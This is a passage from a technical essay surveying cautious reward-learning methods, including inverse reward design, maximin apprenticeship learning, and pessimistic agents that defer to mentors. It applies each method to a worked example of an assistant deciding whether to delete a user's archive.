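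*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to the designers of a robot's reward function. A designer writes the function with certain training environments in mind, and the robot treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The human model gives a written function more probability if the behaviour it produces in training scores well under the true reward function. In the paper's example, the designer thinks of grass, dirt and a target to reach, but forgets about lava. Since the training environments contain no lava, the score a function gives lava doesn't affect behaviour in training, and the robot remains uncertain about lava's true score.

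The test used a simulated grid where 5 per cent of the cells were lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that inferred the range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them mostly avoided it. The second robot still mostly avoided lava when it had no label for it and saw only fifty numerical readings from each cell. Every method did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that had learned only the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

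*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the test on a small scale with a newer method of estimating the uncertainty. The learner knows the reward of every cell in a grid almost exactly, except for one cell whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. If the learner plans with average rewards, it crosses the unknown cell, because that route is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If it subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the route through the cell is worth only 2.7, and the learner takes the detour.

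In all these cases the learner stays cautious however much evidence of the same kind it sees. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a drawback: a robot that avoids unknown terrain because it might be lava will also avoid an unknown pot of gold. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to remedy this, and the assistant can ask questions too.

### Keeping every reward that fits the behaviour

An early approach did not update at all. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the absence of collisions, with unknown weights that are not negative. Their learner chooses the policy, or plan of action for every situation, that solves

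max over policies of min over weights of [learner's reward − expert's reward].

The expert's behaviour rules out no weights. It sets a baseline, and the solution's margin over that baseline is never below zero. The learner therefore does at least as well as the expert whatever the true weights are.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulation. An expert who drove fast and ignored other cars had 1.1 collisions per second, and the learner had 0.5. An expert who tried to hit cars had 2.23 collisions per second and left the road 8 times per second. The learner never hit a car or left the road, and it drove as it did in a trial with no expert.

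That success came from the designers' knowledge that collisions are bad and speed is good. Without that knowledge, they would have to include each feature and its negative, and Syed and Schapire show that the learner can then only imitate the expert. For the assistant, this would mean that nothing the user does could narrow the vacuous set, and the safe course would be to copy the user.

In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) keep every reward function under which the expert's policy is within ε of the best possible, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over those that remain. They do not discuss rules for updating priors, but their method fits all three. If the human model gives the observed behaviour probability 1 under some hypotheses and 0 under the rest, then starting from the vacuous set, full Bayesian updating, maximum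 likelihood and Dempster's rule all leave complete ignorance among the hypotheses that fit. The rules differ only when the human model has intermediate probabilities, such as the assistant's 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1.

In one experiment, an expert moved through a 10-by-10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that also contained a fifth kind. The learner favoured the terrains the expert had favoured and avoided the fifth entirely. In another experiment, the learner balanced a pole on a moving cart with a blue block on one side and a yellow block on the other. After seeing one expert avoid the blue block, it avoided both blocks. After seeing a second expert pass the yellow block, it ranged more widely on that side, because the second demonstration had ruled out the hypotheses under which yellow was dangerous.

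In a small example of theirs, the top route is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, and the bottom route is worth 90 under both. The expert takes the top route. With ε = 25, both reward functions fit the expert's choice, and the learner takes the bottom route because its worst case is 90 rather than 70. Syed and Schapire's learner would take the top route, since the bottom route falls 10 short of the expert under the first function.

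With ε = 0, the only reward functions left are the first one and mixtures that give it a weight of at least 2/3. The top route is worth at least 90 under all of these, so the learner has no reason to avoid it. If the second function is the true one, the expert made a mistake that lost 20 in reward, and the learner has discarded the true function and may repeat the mistake.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far from optimal they are. The learner keeps the reward functions that respect every limit, so a new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set does shrink if the newcomer spends enough time, relative to the declared limit, on combinations of situation and action that no earlier demonstrator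 covered. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations and the newcomer spends a tenth of the time on others, a declared limit below 0.1/20 = 0.005 is enough, on a scale where the rewards for all combinations add up to 1.

Under these conditions, the learner can sometimes recover the right set of rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. But this guarantee holds only if the declared limits are true. If a limit is too low, the learner can exclude the true reward, as in the two-route example.

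Worst-case learners also need a limit on how bad outcomes can be. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour is unbounded, so every policy's worst case is infinitely bad until someone restricts the set, and it is unclear what bias a given restriction introduces. The assistant also depends on its designers for a limit, since they set the value of losing the archive at −60. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to choose the average policy over a bounded part of the set. They also show that a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1, a common way to express having no opinion, makes some expert policies more probable than others.

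At the other extreme, some learners search for the single reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) does this from recorded behaviour. Its proof that the expert is optimal under the learned reward assumes that the expert follows a known formula for imperfect choice and that the record identifies a single reward function. The second assumption removes the ambiguity that cautious methods are meant to handle. If the assistant learned this way, it would settle on h1 after one folder and value deleting at 10, as maximum likelihood does from the vacuous set.

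### Updating one prior and guarding against the worst

Inverse reward design uses Bayes' rule on a single prior. Then, to be cautious, the robot samples reward functions from its updated distribution and plans for the worst one in the sample, so its choice can depend on the sample size. After one unread deletion, h3 has a probability of 0.037 under the assistant's best guess. A sample of 10 has about a 31 per cent chance of including h3, and a sample of 100 has about a 98 per cent chance. If the sample includes h3, deleting has a worst case of −60.

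In a related problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot avoided lava more reliably when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route. They suggest this is because no single sampled reward function then has to give the worst score for every kind of terrain.

They also found that worst-case planning depends on an arbitrary reference point. Adding the same constant to every option's reward under one hypothesis never changes a choice based on averages, but it can change which option has the best worst case. The assistant's designers avoided the question by giving asking the value 5 under every hypothesis. Suppose they had instead measured both options against deleting, so that deleting is worth 0 and asking is worth −5 under h1, 3 under h2 and 65 under h3. After one unread deletion, asking would have a worst case of −1.81 over the full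 Bayesian set, which is below 0, so the assistant would delete everything even though only the reference point had changed. Whichever option the designers choose as the reference wins unless the other is better under every prior.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, blend the two attitudes. They also update a single prior, and then choose the policy that maximizes

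λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average reward in the worst cases),

where the worst cases are, for instance, the worst 5 per cent of the updated distribution. They regard planning for the worst of all possible rewards as too conservative. An autonomous car that meets an unfamiliar object should be careful, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can carry on. This is close to Hill's view that the degree of caution should depend on the stakes.

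Their main test gave a learner one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator kept to white cells, which suggested that red was worse but not how much worse. A learner that optimized only average reward took a short cut through the red cells. A maximin learner based on Syed and Schapire's avoided red, but its attempt to match the demonstration made it move partly at random, and it did not always finish quickly. The blended learner did better than the maximin one on both average and worst-case reward, and λ controlled how readily it crossed red.

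The average over the worst 5 per cent is the lowest expected value over all distributions that raise each hypothesis's probability by a factor of at most 20. Blending it with the overall average gives a set very like the designers' ε-contamination, but built after the evidence rather than before it. With λ = 0.8, deleting everything is worth 0.8 × 5.63 + 0.2 × (−43.93) = −4.28 after one unread deletion. When the same 0.2 weight was left open before the evidence, the full Bayesian value was higher, at 2.73, because the evidence against h3 also reduced the weight that Q had given it. After two deletions the blended value is 5.93, so the assistant deletes.

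### Guarding against what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, derive a safety guarantee from hypotheses that the learner cannot tell apart. Their learner has one prior over a very large set of world models. After each observation, it ranks the models by updated probability, keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds β, and plans for the worst of those. It can also defer to a mentor, which is a person or policy it trusts to choose safe actions.

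For any event E that has never happened, one possible model matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The two models predict the same observations until then, so watching longer does not change the odds between them. If β is high enough, the pessimistic learner never drops the second model and will not be the first to cause E. The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it, as long as the list of models includes the second model.

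The probability that the learner breaks this rule is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the ratio of the punishing model's probability to it. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, β has to be 0.99999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent.

The same proof limits the assistant's risk. If a hypothesis is true, the chance that its probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. Deleting is worth more than 5 only if the probability of h3 falls below 1/14 under every prior, including the corner prior with Q on h3, which started h3 at 0.36. So if h3 is true, the chance that the full Bayesian assistant ever deletes everything is below 20 per cent under any correct human model. With the human model in the example, it was 1.6 per cent.

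A cutoff on total probability can drop a rare but disastrous hypothesis. After one unread deletion, h1 and h2 together have a probability of 0.963 under the best guess. With β = 0.95, Cohen and Hutter's method would drop h3, and the assistant would still ask, but only because deleting is worth 2 under h2. If deleting were worth 6 under h2, the assistant would delete everything, however large the loss under h3.

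Cohen and Hutter also prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as its mentor and defers less and less often. They do not offer a practical algorithm, because the calculation is only feasible for very simple lists of models.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar guarantee from a simpler design that doesn't take the worst case over a set of models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it treats anything unprecedented as a gamble with little to gain and much to lose. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor takes over when the expected reward falls to −1 or below, so with L = 999, a probability of 1 in 500 is enough to trigger the takeover.

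Ebtekar and Cohen contrast their approach with maxmin expected utility over several priors, since their agent remains an ordinary Bayesian. The assistant could do something similar. If losing the archive had been valued at −78 instead of −60, it would have asked after the first unread deletion, even using only its best guess. Raising the penalty is simpler than choosing a set of priors and a rule for updating it, but the designers then have to decide how much to exaggerate the loss.

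They prove that the agent will not be the first to cause any event with a short description if L is large enough, and that it eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. The necessary L doubles with every extra bit in the description. Like Cohen and Hutter's learner, the agent cannot run on a real computer in its exact form, and it avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones.

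Other recent work gives cautious agents different fallback options. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent can earn high reward and avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor in environments where some mistakes are permanent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. The agent can abstain and receive 0, or act and receive at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. The paper's guarantee assumes that similar situations have similar rewards. Without this assumption, every unfamiliar situation would have an unlimited worst case, and the agent would have to abstain in all of them, like an assistant with a vacuous set.

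| Learner | What it keeps after watching | Closest match among the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire | every nonnegative weighting of the features | none, since behaviour only sets a baseline |
| Huang and colleagues | every reward under which the expert is nearly optimal | all three, from the vacuous set |
| *BiCQL-ML* | the likeliest reward | maximum likelihood, from the vacuous set |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | a sample from one updated distribution | Bayes' rule on one prior, then the worst case in the sample |
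| Brown and colleagues | one updated distribution | Bayes' rule on one prior, then a set built around the result |
| Cohen and Hutter | the most probable models, up to a share β | Bayes' rule on one prior, then a cutoff |

All these learners begin with either a single prior or every possible reward, whereas the assistant begins with a limited set of priors around a best guess. Their test results therefore give only indirect evidence about how the full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood rules would perform for the assistant.

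### When the human model is wrong

So far the human model has been right and only the prior has been uncertain. Suppose instead that users who want the archive kept delete most freely, because they have already copied everything worth saving into it. Under h3 the user then deletes a folder unread with probability 0.9, although the designers believe this probability is 0.1.

With the correct figure, the first deletion is most likely under the corner prior with Q on h3, so a learner using maximum-likelihood updating would keep that prior and value deleting everything at −21.69. With the designers' figure, the learner discards that prior, values deleting everything at 6.81, and does it. Starting from the vacuous set, the learner does even worse. It becomes certain of h1 and gives zero probability to h3, which is the true hypothesis and, on the correct figures, the most likely one.

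Full Bayesian updating discards no priors, but this protects the assistant only a little longer. After the user deletes two folders unread, the assistant values deleting at 7.94, so it deletes too. If h3 is true, the user now deletes both of the first two folders with probability 0.81 instead of 0.01. Each deletion should have raised the odds of h3 against h1 by an eighth, but the assistant divides them by eight. The set of priors guards against a mistaken starting opinion, but the assistant misreads the evidence in the same way under every prior.

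The assistant is unlikely to notice the error, because a user who deletes nine folders in ten fits h1 quite well. The designers expect a user to delete eight in ten under h1. Even if the assistant knew both rates, it would need to observe about 80 folders on average before the evidence favoured the correct explanation by 20 to 1.

Kim and colleagues found a comparable failure in methods that fit a reward function to behaviour by likelihood, which tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it isn't optimal. They prove that one can construct data on which two standard estimators remain wrong by a fixed amount, while their bound on the error of their own set-based method shrinks towards zero. One of the estimators uses a probability model of imperfect choice, and the other uses rankings of demonstrators. The set-based method needs declared error limits instead of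 a probability for each action, and an overconfident limit does the same damage as the designers' 0.1.

The results of Brown and colleagues also depended on how reliable they assumed the person to be. When their model allowed the demonstrator occasional mistakes, the learner with the most cautious setting departed from the demonstration in one cell. When they assumed a more reliable demonstrator, that learner copied every action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leaves out systematic biases. They add that their method cannot work well unless the hypotheses include the true reward function or something close to it. The guarantees of Cohen and Hutter and of Ebtekar and Cohen likewise assume that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers.

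One response is to make the human model ambiguous too, as Lin and Payró's rule for unknown sources allows. Suppose the designers allow any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 for an unread deletion under h3, and the assistant updates every prior with each of these probabilities. The worst case for deleting everything is then −21.69 after one unread deletion and −25.36 after two, and it approaches −60 as the unread deletions continue. The assistant never deletes, which is right if it cannot tell whether an unread deletion counts for or against the archive.

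Maximum likelihood, applied to the pairs of priors and figures, also gives −21.69 after the first deletion. This rule is cautious here only because the dangerous explanation fits the evidence best. Under either rule, more deletions of the same kind cannot resolve the doubt, so the assistant has to learn about the archive another way, such as by asking.
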